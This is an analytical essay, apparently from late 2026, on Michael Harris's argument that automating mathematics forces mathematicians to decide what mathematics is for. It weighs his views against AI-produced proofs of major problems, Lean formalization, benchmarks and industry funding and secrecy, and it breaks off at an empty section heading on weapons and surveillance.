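# Michael Harris on who decides what mathematics is for when it is automated

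## Who is Michael Harris, and which parts of mathematics are being automated?

Michael Harris is an American number theorist at Columbia University. Since 2021 he has written *Silicon Reckoner*, a newsletter about how computers and the companies that build them are affecting pure mathematics. He argues that automating mathematics changes its aims as well as its methods, so somebody has to choose those aims, and that technology companies now do much of the choosing. In June 2026 he co-wrote the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a statement of values and recommendations for the profession. When he started the newsletter, a machine that could do research in pure mathematics was still mostly a prediction. By December 2026, AI systems had settled several of the best-known open problems in the field.

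Harris's mathematical research is in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects the arithmetic of whole numbers to the study of symmetry. He and Richard Taylor proved the local Langlands conjecture for GL(n), the group of invertible n-by-n matrices, over p-adic fields. He also contributed to the proof of the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the number of solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation varies from one prime to the next.

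Outside the field, readers know Harris for *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015), a book about mathematics as a way of life. In much of it, he objects that people who defend pure mathematics to the public often promise it will prove useful one day, but seldom say useful to whom, or from whose point of view. He later made the same complaint when colleagues used the words "progress" and "better" about automation.

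That turn came around 2020. In a set of course slides, *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, Harris (2020) listed six reasons not to trust humans with mathematics: they are sentimental, they are mortal, they make mistakes, they are political, they get bored and they are imprecise. The list is ironic, but parts of it follow complaints that colleagues had made seriously. The entry on mortality comes from Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, who worries that some proofs survive only in the heads of a few experts. A few months later, in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, Harris (2021) considered a future in which every proof must be certified by a machine. He told the audience that he would try not to answer the title question, because he wanted to work out what a person must already believe about mathematics to find it sensible.

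Harris opened *Silicon Reckoner* later in 2021 with a list of promises. He would make no forecasts, not even the comforting one that mathematicians will never submit to automated checkers. He would not say that anything "is not mathematics", and would ask who has the standing to say so. He would deny having any technical knowledge of the software, even where he had a fair idea of how it worked, because he did not want his competence to become the issue. He would also state the views he disagreed with most in their strongest form.

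Because Harris has sworn off prediction, he cannot lose the argument merely because machines went on to prove many theorems. He also disclaims all technical understanding, so he has to rest his case mostly on politics, ethics and the history of the profession rather than on what the systems can or cannot do. His newsletter is correspondingly broad. Between March and August 2025 he reviewed a book on the AI industry, shared a French university union's statement about refusing to work with AI, and assembled his own benchmark (a fixed set of problems for scoring AI systems).

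### Checking proofs and finding them

Harris calls the automation of mathematics "mechanization", a term that covers two activities that are easy to confuse. In proof checking, a computer verifies a finished proof supplied by a person or a program. In proof finding, a computer looks for a proof of a statement that nobody has proved.

Mathematicians accepted computer checking of proofs first. Harris dates this acceptance from Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to verify his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on too much computation for human referees to vouch for it. Using computers to find theorems and proofs has a longer record of disappointment. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Harris recounts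 that the Fredkin Foundation later offered a prize for a substantial theorem in which the computer had played a major role, and asked the American Mathematical Society to administer the prize. The money was eventually withdrawn. By contrast, IBM's Deep Blue team won the foundation's $100,000 chess prize in 1997.

Both activities now depend on formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a symbolic language so exact that a computer can check every step. Formalization is based on an idea Harris calls Leibnizian, that a proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, and that a theorem is the last formula in such a sequence.

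A small case shows what this involves. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, as a mathematician would write it:

*Write the numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even.*

And here is the same argument with the steps spelled out:

1. Definition: an integer k is even if there is an integer c with k = 2c.
2. Assumption: m and n are even integers.
3. From 1 and 2, there is an integer a with m = 2a.
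4. From 1 and 2, there is an integer b with n = 2b.
5. Substituting, m + n = 2a + 2b.
6. By the distributive law, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).
7. The sum of two integers is an integer, so a + b is an integer.
8. Taking c = a + b in the definition, m + n is even.

The long version contains nothing that would surprise anyone who followed the short one, but it leaves no room for a mistake to go unnoticed. Suppose the author had written 2a for both numbers. The proof would then show only that doubling an even number gives an even number. A friendly reader might correct the mistake without noticing it, but a program would stop at the fourth line, because nothing in the assumptions makes n equal to the same 2a.

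A program that does this work is called a proof assistant. The most important one here is Lean, which began at Microsoft and has a large shared library, mathlib, of results that users have already formalized. The library makes the labor bearable because an author can cite the distributive law, or a hard theorem, without proving it again, but there is still a lot of work. In Harris's slides, a man called Kevin (a reference to Buzzard) tells a computer that the polynomial X has degree 1, X² has degree 2, X³ has degree 3, and so on. The computer, in the voice of HAL from *2001*, replies that it does not see that. A person sees the pattern after three cases, but a formal proof needs a statement about every whole number n, a first case, and an argument that takes the claim from n to n + 1.

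Harris and Buzzard, who are friends, disagree about whether this pedantry improves mathematics. Buzzard observes that Lean will reject the usual intuitive argument with triangles that the derivative of sine is cosine, and he thinks this teaches undergraduates what a proof is. Harris guesses that for most of the eighteenth century that argument *was* the proof. He says that anyone who calls the later version better should explain why.

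### One proposes, the other refuses

Large language models changed how much work formalization takes. They learn from a vast body of text to produce more text, and they can suggest a lemma, a construction or a whole proof strategy. They can also state a false step as confidently as a true one. A proof assistant, by contrast, rejects invalid inferences but does not come up with clever ideas on its own.

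The model and the proof assistant work in a loop. The model writes a few lines of Lean, and the proof assistant either accepts them or returns an error message showing what remains unproved. The model then uses the message to try something else, if necessary thousands of times, without a human checking each attempt. The model can also find the argument in ordinary mathematical language first and translate it into Lean afterwards. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes work done in that order. A model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI puts the computing cost of finding all the solutions at roughly $2,000.

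Lean can verify that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem mathematicians meant. A person still has to check that by reading the definitions, because one missing condition can turn a famous conjecture into an easy exercise, and Lean would accept a proof of the exercise.

This matters more when results arrive in bulk. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of results in a public repository and announced it in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 open problems in it. OpenAI listed 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% had complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, a rate Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. By then, nobody had compared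 the formal statements with the original problems.

### What AI had proved by December 2026

The collection was one of several developments that year. An internal OpenAI model had already disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding guess about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, describes the effect on the International Congress of Mathematicians, which opened days later. Terence Tao, one of the most famous living mathematicians, told the congress that AI had brought on "a crisis in our mathematical values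 and practices".

In September an OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians.

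Work on the Riemann hypothesis best shows the pace. This conjecture, made in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of zeros proved to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof, but on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with Claude, released a full proof.

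The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and has passed several independent checks, so the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Two further results followed in the first week of December. The first concerns operators, which generalize matrices to infinite dimensions. A matrix of complex numbers always has an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix only stretches, turns or sends to zero. The line in that direction is an invariant subspace, meaning that the matrix maps it into itself. In infinite dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvector. For example, the operator that shifts an infinite sequence one place to the right and puts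 a zero in front has none, but it still has an invariant subspace, because it maps sequences that begin with zero to other sequences that begin with zero. The invariant subspace problem was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space (a space, possibly of infinite dimension, with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space.

The answer is no. On 2 December Anthropic released a paper and a Lean proof in which an internal Claude model constructs an operator that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) is an example of how such proofs are now checked. The site rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three separately written checking programs. It found no skipped steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The auditors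 also read the formal statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces, a check that Lean cannot do. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces, so with a looser definition the result would not have been new.

The second result, from OpenAI, is in topology. Topologists count two spaces as the same if a continuous map matches them point for point and its inverse is also continuous. Smooth equivalence also requires the map and its inverse to have derivatives of every order. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth, although its inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero. The line is still smoothly equivalent to itself through a different map, so proving that two spaces are not smoothly equivalent requires showing that no map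 between them is smooth in both directions.

According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in 1982 and Grigori Perelman settled the three-dimensional conjecture in 2002–2003, but the smooth question in dimension four stayed open, as Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) recounts. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved it. The papers compute an invariant, a quantity that must agree for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, and find that it disagrees. One approach uses Khovanov homology, an algebraic theory that grew out of the study of knots, and the other counts objects called monopoles. GeekRadar explains that the Lean proof follows the monopole approach and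 establishes a single counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Lean did not check the papers' further result that there are infinitely many such counterexamples.

The Khovanov route builds on "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had defined with two colleagues before leaving research mathematics to work with Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but noted that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense! That's how late 2026 mathematics works, isn't it?" Morrison started a repository for the missing formalization and invited readers to have their AIs work on it.

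### What Harris does and does not object to

When Harris began the newsletter, he wrote that he had no difficulty believing that mechanization is part of the future of mathematics. He questioned the further step of believing that mechanization *is* the future of mathematics. Buzzard once asked on Harris's blog whether Harris might be a Luddite, and Harris bristled at the comparison, "as if theorems were of the same nature as textiles". He set aside the question of whether the machines are truly intelligent, saying he was unqualified to answer it.

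Harris's own questions are about purpose and control. He complained in 2020 that most articles on the subject discuss whether automation is good or bad and whether it will work, but not what the work is for or who benefits. In his 2021 talk, he gave an example of how control can change hands. Mathematicians used to give their manuscripts to professional technical typists. After the typesetting system LaTeX arrived, the typists lost their jobs and authors took over the typing. As far as Harris could tell, publishers had made that decision and the leaders of the profession had gone along with it. He predicted no date for the next step, in which preparing a proof for a machine checker would become as easy as typing LaTeX and then become obligatory. Morrison's joke suggests that people can come to expect this before any publisher requires it.

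## Why does Harris say automation makes mathematicians decide what mathematics is for?

Harris set out his main argument in 2021, in the first post of *Silicon Reckoner*. Practically everything mathematicians had written about mechanization presented it as a way to make mathematics better at reaching its goals. Harris thought they had missed that the goals would change too. His argument goes roughly like this:

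1. To say that a change makes mathematics better, a person needs some goals to judge it by.
2. If mechanization is as radical as its promoters claim, it will change the goals of mathematics along with the methods.
3. At the end of the process, "mathematics" will mean something very different from what it meant at the beginning.
4. So the goals that mathematicians have now cannot settle whether mechanization makes mathematics better.
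5. People can still ask whether mechanization is a good thing, but to answer they have to say what they want mathematics for.

Harris goes further at the fourth step and calls the question of whether mathematics will get better "literally nonsensical". This seems too strong. Suppose a restaurant closes its dining room and becomes a delivery kitchen. It may be pointless to ask whether it is now a better restaurant, but it is worse for the regulars who used to meet their friends there and better for a customer with a broken leg. Mathematicians can likewise judge an automated future by what they care about now, even if their successors will care about something else. Harris does so himself when he objects to proofs that nobody understands. A weaker form of his argument still works, because people who say "better" without naming a goal leave out the part that others might dispute.

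Harris's argument also depends on the change being radical, and mathematicians have absorbed computer proofs before. In *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay in Boston Review in June 2026, Harris recounts the history of the four color theorem, which says that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of 1,200 hours of computing. Nobody seriously doubted the argument behind the calculations, but the British mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that there could be no personal understanding of a proof if part of it was "hidden away in a box". One opaque proof did not change the goals of the field, and mathematicians still wanted proofs they could follow. Harris's argument has much force only if opaque proofs become common, and in 2021 he was relying on the promoters' claim that they would.

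### What if correctness stays fixed?

A natural reply to Harris is that automation leaves some of mathematicians' goals unchanged. Mathematicians have always wanted valid proofs, so if computers catch more errors, mathematics is better in that respect.

Hales had a practical reason to think so. The referees of his Kepler proof worked for years until, in words Harris quotes, they "became exhausted and quit". After Hales's team spent eleven years formalizing the proof, he said the referees' opinion of its correctness no longer mattered. John Harrison, an engineer at Intel, has defended formalization as another step in mathematics' long movement towards clarity and precision. Emily Riehl, who uses it to teach undergraduates at Johns Hopkins, says it reveals "invisible mathematics" that a proof on paper obscures. If Riehl is right, formalization can help people understand a proof as well as trust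 it.

A recent case shows how slowly people find errors without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on 20 November, the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

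So machines can serve the goal of correctness, but people can still disagree about whether mathematics as a whole gets better, because they can disagree about how much correctness is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics today scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for understanding, and that an automated mathematics would score 1.0 and 0.4. Give correctness a weight *w* and understanding the remaining 1 − *w*. The total changes by 0.1*w* − 0.4(1 − *w*), which is positive only if *w* is above 0.8. Two people who agree on all the scores will therefore disagree about whether this is an improvement if one sets *w* at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. If automation raised both scores, mathematics would improve under any weights and Harris would have much less to argue about, so much of his argument depends on whether understanding really suffers.

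Correctness may not stay the same goal either, though in one recent case it seems more natural to say that the goal stayed the same and the tests got stricter. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a short series of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own reliability.

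The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof released with it. The theorem is still proved, but anyone who asks whether "the proof" is correct is now asking about two different texts. Harris had wondered in Boston Review how anyone would know that a formal version expresses the same understanding as the readable one, and in this case it did not.

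Some Lean users think Harris misdescribes them. He replied in early 2022, in Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*, after finding their discussions of him in their public chat archive. He objected to the view that mathematicians are wrong not to adopt formalization and will eventually have to, but not to anyone finding it interesting, enlightening or fun. He conceded that nobody in the chat was advocating that view, so by his own account most of the people who felt attacked were not his target.

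In the same post, Harris called formalization a marginal concern for mathematicians and thought it would probably remain one unless money from the technology industry changed who does mathematics. The first claim is now out of date, because by November 2026 mathematicians relied on Lean to decide within a day whether to believe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Good mathematics and good for people

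Correctness and understanding are goods within mathematics. In the opening post of *Silicon Reckoner*, Harris borrows a distinction from Paul Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education, to ask about goods outside it. Ernest calls pure mathematics good from an *epistemic* perspective if it is clearly expressed, well justified and in line with the standards of the community of mathematicians. It is good from an *ethical* perspective if it benefits humankind and contributes to human flourishing. Mathematics can be epistemically good without being ethically good. For example, a model that accurately predicts where a missile will land is epistemically good applied mathematics, whether or not the missile benefits humankind.

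Mechanization is supposed to improve mathematics from the epistemic perspective, or at least from one version of it. Harris replies that it would instead replace that version with a new one, in which the community of mathematicians is optional. Ernest's definition relies on that community's standards, and it is unclear whose standards would apply if machines wrote proofs for other machines to check. Harris also thinks both sides have neglected the ethical perspective, since he cannot see how replacing human mathematicians would help anyone flourish.

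Harris calls the stakes "existential", by which he means that they concern the nature of mathematics, or how mathematicians understand what they are doing, rather than the survival of humanity, as the word usually implies in writing about AI. A discipline could change in this way and still keep its journals, departments and prizes.

Harris argues that if mathematicians don't decide what mathematics is for, other people will decide for them. Unless mathematicians can describe a measure of value by which human mathematics is worth having, he wrote, "the forces that make decisions about this sort of thing" will declare his vocation obsolete.

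He returned to the theme in *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values*, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 2024. In the abstract, he criticizes his colleagues for failing to "live deliberately", a phrase from Thoreau's *Walden*. In particular, he faults them for contemplating a mechanical future for mathematics without paying attention to wider society's debates about technology and AI.

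### Understanding as a gift

In Boston Review, Harris gives his own answer to what mathematics is for. He begins with the Belgian mathematician Stefaan Vaes, who told the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians do their work because they like it. Harris thinks this makes mathematical research one of the few remaining examples of unalienated labor, a Marxist term for work whose purpose and product belong to the person doing it. He also cites Henri Poincaré, who called mathematics a "free creative art".

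When mathematicians want to sound more serious, they say they are after understanding. The word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten of that year's grant proposals from Harris's department to the National Science Foundation. William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, made the best-known statement of this aim when he wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". He admitted that this sounds almost circular.

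Philosophers have tried to give a better account of what it means to understand a proof, but Harris notes that no two of them agree. On one account, it means being able to reconstruct the proof's underlying plan. On another, it is a set of abilities that let a person carry out such reasoning successfully. Harris does not choose between them, so it is hard to tell from his essay exactly when a proof fails to provide understanding.

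He is more definite that mathematicians pass their understanding on, through proofs, diagrams and definitions that everyone must be free to use, "otherwise they don't count as mathematics". He concludes that mathematics only makes sense as a gift economy, with no trade secrets. This is hard to reconcile with his promise in 2021 not to say that anything "is not mathematics". It also seems false as a description. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. It would be strange to say that Cocks's idea became mathematics only when the agency released it.

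Harris once wrote that pure mathematicians value their work for a kind of understanding whose worth the market does not determine. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who uses Lean, objected that Harris had no right to speak for all mathematicians. In his *Silicon Reckoner* reply, Harris agreed and pointed out that he had already called his own sentence "abusive and rather underhanded". The gift economy is probably best read the same way, as an ideal he wants colleagues to adopt and defend.

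Understanding is not enough on its own either. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, separate a *logical* notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. They think a real solution needs both. Their example of an intelligible argument that fell short logically is a standard one, and it comes from Thurston, whom Harris relies on most to argue for understanding. Critics in 1993 complained that Thurston's great insight into a class of three-dimensional spaces lacked sufficiently complete proofs and could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others.

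### Counting solved problems

Whoever designs a benchmark must decide what earns a point, and that decision assumes an answer to what mathematics is for. Benchmarks usually award points for correct solutions to problems that somebody else has set.

First Proof was an attempt by mathematicians to set a better test. Harris writes in Boston Review that an international group designed its ten problems because the AI industry had paid little attention to research-level questions. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed to have solved most of them. The organizers criticized both companies for lack of transparency and said DeepMind had broken the rules with "undisclosed human guidance".

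Harris was more interested in another point that surprised the organizers. One of them, Andrew Blumberg, told him that mathematicians tend to assume a colleague has written a proof in good faith, because the colleague has a reputation to lose. Machines have no such constraint and can produce "an endless succession of wrong proofs". Harris takes this to show that understanding depends on a shared culture. It may show only that readers had been using reputation as an easy way to screen for errors. A proof assistant could do that screening without any shared culture, though readers would still have to work out what the proofs that pass mean.

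Harris had already tried writing a benchmark. He published the first two questions in April 2025 and the full list in July. The July post opens by recalling a time when it was more obvious that thinking was "the mark of the human animal" and not "a tedious backstage task". An ordinary benchmark treats thinking as a backstage task because it scores only the final result. He followed the list with a post on "progressive defeatism and its implications".

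The title *Knowledge Collapse* comes from an economic model by a team led by Daron Acemoglu. In the model, people can rely on AI agents to solve particular problems so heavily that human knowledge eventually disappears. Harris observes that the problems in mathematical benchmarks are of this kind. He thinks the more immediate danger is that peer review will collapse under a flood of plausible papers.

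OpenAI's October collection of results raised similar worries on a larger scale. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the model failed on the vast majority of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, but each success settled a problem that mathematicians might have spent years on. An anonymous joke online compared the release to "the Final Ten Minutes of 500 Previously Unreleased Films". Terence Tao complained that people were "harvesting" open problems in a way that left whole fields less fertile.

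Tao (2026) had used the Navier–Stokes problem to explain the worry on Mastodon in September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so a solution would not change much for them. The problem matters mostly for the mathematics that people develop while working on it. Tao feared that a solution generated mainly by AI would answer the question but "contaminate" it as a source of further advances.

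Other mathematicians were calmer about October's results. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin expected colleagues to study them and eventually find uses for them, and said there was no hurry. Jeremy Avigad, who runs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon, thought OpenAI was generally right to release its results, because secrecy goes against the spirit of mathematics. Harris holds a similar principle, so he can't object to publishing proofs in bulk on the basis of the gift economy alone.

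### The Riemann hypothesis, before and after the proof

Five months before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, Harris wrote in Boston Review about why people wanted a proof. His explanation depends on the connection between the hypothesis and randomness. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a number *x*. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which for a million is 1,000. Similarly, after a million coin tosses, the number of heads will usually be within 1,000 of half a million.

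Harris says that if the primes strayed further than this, mathematicians would want to know why. He cites Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, and adds that the absence of such a coincidence must have a reason too. On this account, mathematicians wanted a proof so they could learn the reason.

Harris concludes that the companies wanted attention and the prestige that brings in investment. He finds the argument that a proof would matter for encryption totally unconvincing, since computers had already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose. He also reported that many mathematicians dreaded an ending in which a million-line proof marked the defeat of human understanding.

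The actual proof has 17 million lines. Alpöge belongs partly to both sides of Harris's division, because he works for Anthropic but had hoped since his student days to attack the problem. He guided Claude for months and supplied some of the early ideas. He says that Claude then far outpaced him and that he is still not an expert in parts of the argument.

Checking the proof took about a day. Buzzard had recently published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them. The formal statement was already in Lean's library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the independent checkers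 accepted the whole proof as valid in under 28 minutes.

Understanding the result is taking longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them and put this one last. On a first look, the argument seemed to him to use the full power of recent work on the Langlands program, Harris's own field. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

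People do already know something about how the proof works. Within a day, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had mapped it in three stages:

1. Number theory puts a ceiling on certain sums over the primes, across stretches of numbers as far out as one likes.
2. A zero of Riemann's function to the right of the critical line would leave a trace in those stretches that the ceiling rules out, so there are no such zeros.
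3. A symmetry of the function pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either, and they must all lie on the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which uses long chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The chains have about √*x* links, or about a thousand when *x* is a million. Someone who thinks that understanding means reconstructing a proof's plan could call this outline a good start. But it does not yet explain why the ceiling holds, which is the kind of reason Harris was asking for.

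De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done this. But "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and all of these are now theorems, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Harris's account of why mathematicians wanted a proof leaves out this benefit, which they got without anyone understanding the argument.

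The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof from October that human experts have unpacked, with implications that one of them called "staggering". The theorem, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Its proof was the only paper in OpenAI's collection that a person had edited. Mathematicians clearly want to unpack the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis too. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

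When Anthropic's model made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August, the company presented the result as evidence of what models like Claude can do for mathematicians. In November, *Scientific American* ran a headline that began "Anthropic mathematician proves Riemann hypothesis", although nobody, including the mathematician, could explain the whole proof at the time.

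## How does industry set the agenda, on Harris's account?

Harris thinks technology companies gain influence over mathematics in several ways. They have their own reasons to automate it, they have far more money than universities, they buy mathematicians' time, they keep their methods secret, and some of them work with the military. He also accuses his colleagues of hiding the companies' choices by talking about AI as if it were a force of nature. He made these arguments before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so its announcement and the mass release of papers in October are a fair test of them.

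### Why companies want mathematics

In Boston Review, Harris writes that AI companies see mathematics as the purest form of reasoning, and so see automating it as a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports the same motive. Harris also quotes Geordie Williamson, an Australian mathematician who has worked with industry, warning a conference audience that the labs "are not primarily motivated by intellectual curiosity".

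The other motive Harris attributes to industry is winning a trophy such as a Millennium Prize. The prize is worth a million dollars, which he says is less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025. A million dollars every ten minutes is about $53 billion a year, so companies presumably want the prestige and the investors it attracts more than the prize money.

A commenter on Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, who wrote about Google as "we", disagreed and called it a common misconception that AI companies want to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick. The commenter admitted that people at Google with mathematical backgrounds had got overexcited about early results, but said they tried problems on their products for fun. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company does not intend to claim the prize and that the release is meant to report on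 its models' progress. Such a report is partly advertising, even if the people who did the work enjoyed it, so both sides may be right.

### 500 years of doctorates

Harris writes that the United States lost 200 mathematics PhDs this year because of cuts to graduate programs, and that the combined market value of the AI labs and mathematical startups could pay for 200 a year for the next 500 years.

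That makes 100,000 doctorates. Harris gives neither the total market value nor the cost of a doctorate, but each $10 billion of market value would provide $100,000 per student. If a doctorate costs $500,000, or $100,000 a year for five years, the companies would have to be worth a combined $50 billion.

Market value is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares, and the price would collapse if the owners tried to sell everything to pay for graduate students. The money a startup has raised is therefore a better guide to what it can spend. Harris mentions that Harmonic, which wants to build "mathematical superintelligence", has raised over a quarter of a billion dollars. At $500,000 each, $250 million would pay for 500 doctorates, enough to replace the lost places for two and a half years.

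Two hundred doctorates a year at $500,000 each cost $100 million. An endowment of $2.5 billion that earned 4% a year above inflation could pay that indefinitely, so nobody needs to set aside 500 years of funding in advance. Harris is therefore right that the lost places are cheap by the industry's standards, but he doesn't show that the companies had anything to do with the cuts.

Money can still influence mathematics by changing where mathematicians work. Quanta Magazine reports that some are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and startups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Salary is not always the reason. According to Coda Story, Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist who has written at length about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, said he would work on safety at OpenAI. One mathematics professor still called his departure "a dick move".

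### Paid by the hour

In late January 2026, a company called Handshake AI emailed members of Harris's department. It offered $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week through February, to help train a model to read, interpret and summarize published research. Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labor, because the results would belong to the firm that commissioned the project, and he presumes the mathematicians would never learn its name. He compares them to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who have earned less than $2 an hour for small online tasks. The mathematicians would earn about a hundred to two hundred times as much but have no more say over the product.

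By this standard, some ordinary academic work is alienated too. A mathematician who referees a paper for a commercial journal is unpaid, and the publisher sells the result. But the referee knows which journal it is and usually wants the paper to be correct. The Handshake offer seems worse because a mathematician could spend weeks improving a system without knowing who will use it or what for.

Harris suspects that mathematicians' hidden work explains much of what the models can do. In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, he reports a reply from Tony Feng, who has extensive experience with the leading models. Feng thinks people overestimate how much of the models' mathematical ability comes from deliberate training. He says that most academics who collaborate with AI companies only give feedback or join side projects for fun, and that he passed on none of his own expertise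 when he trained models. He thinks mathematical intelligence arises, to a first approximation, from statistical pattern matching at huge scale.

If Feng is right, the companies depend less on their hired mathematicians than Harris supposes. Mathematicians would then have less power over the companies, because ignoring Handshake's emails would not slow the work much.

### Aletheia's 28 authors

Outsiders have little way of checking what Feng says. When a philosopher asked Claude Fable about it, Claude cited a January 2025 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model being trained attempts each problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Harris replied that this was "ancient history" and settled nothing about current systems. He joked that only a philosopher-king with subpoena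 power could find out how much mathematics goes into the training.

Harris's main example of secrecy is Aletheia, a Google DeepMind project. In March 2026 it proved a theorem in algebraic geometry that Harris considers interesting, supposedly with complete autonomy. Harris writes in Boston Review that trade secrecy and nondisclosure agreements conceal the details of the training, and that the article introducing Aletheia had 28 authors, a quarter of them mathematicians. He asks how much of the autonomy really came from those people.

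The number of authors doesn't show whether Aletheia had help with the proof. Although 28 people worked on the system, it may have proved the theorem without help, just as a pocket calculator finds a square root without help from the engineers who designed it. To find out whether somebody guided Aletheia towards this proof, a critic would need a record of what people typed while it was running. Harris has a stronger case when he complains that the companies don't routinely provide such records, which was also a problem in First Proof.

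### Weapons and surveillance

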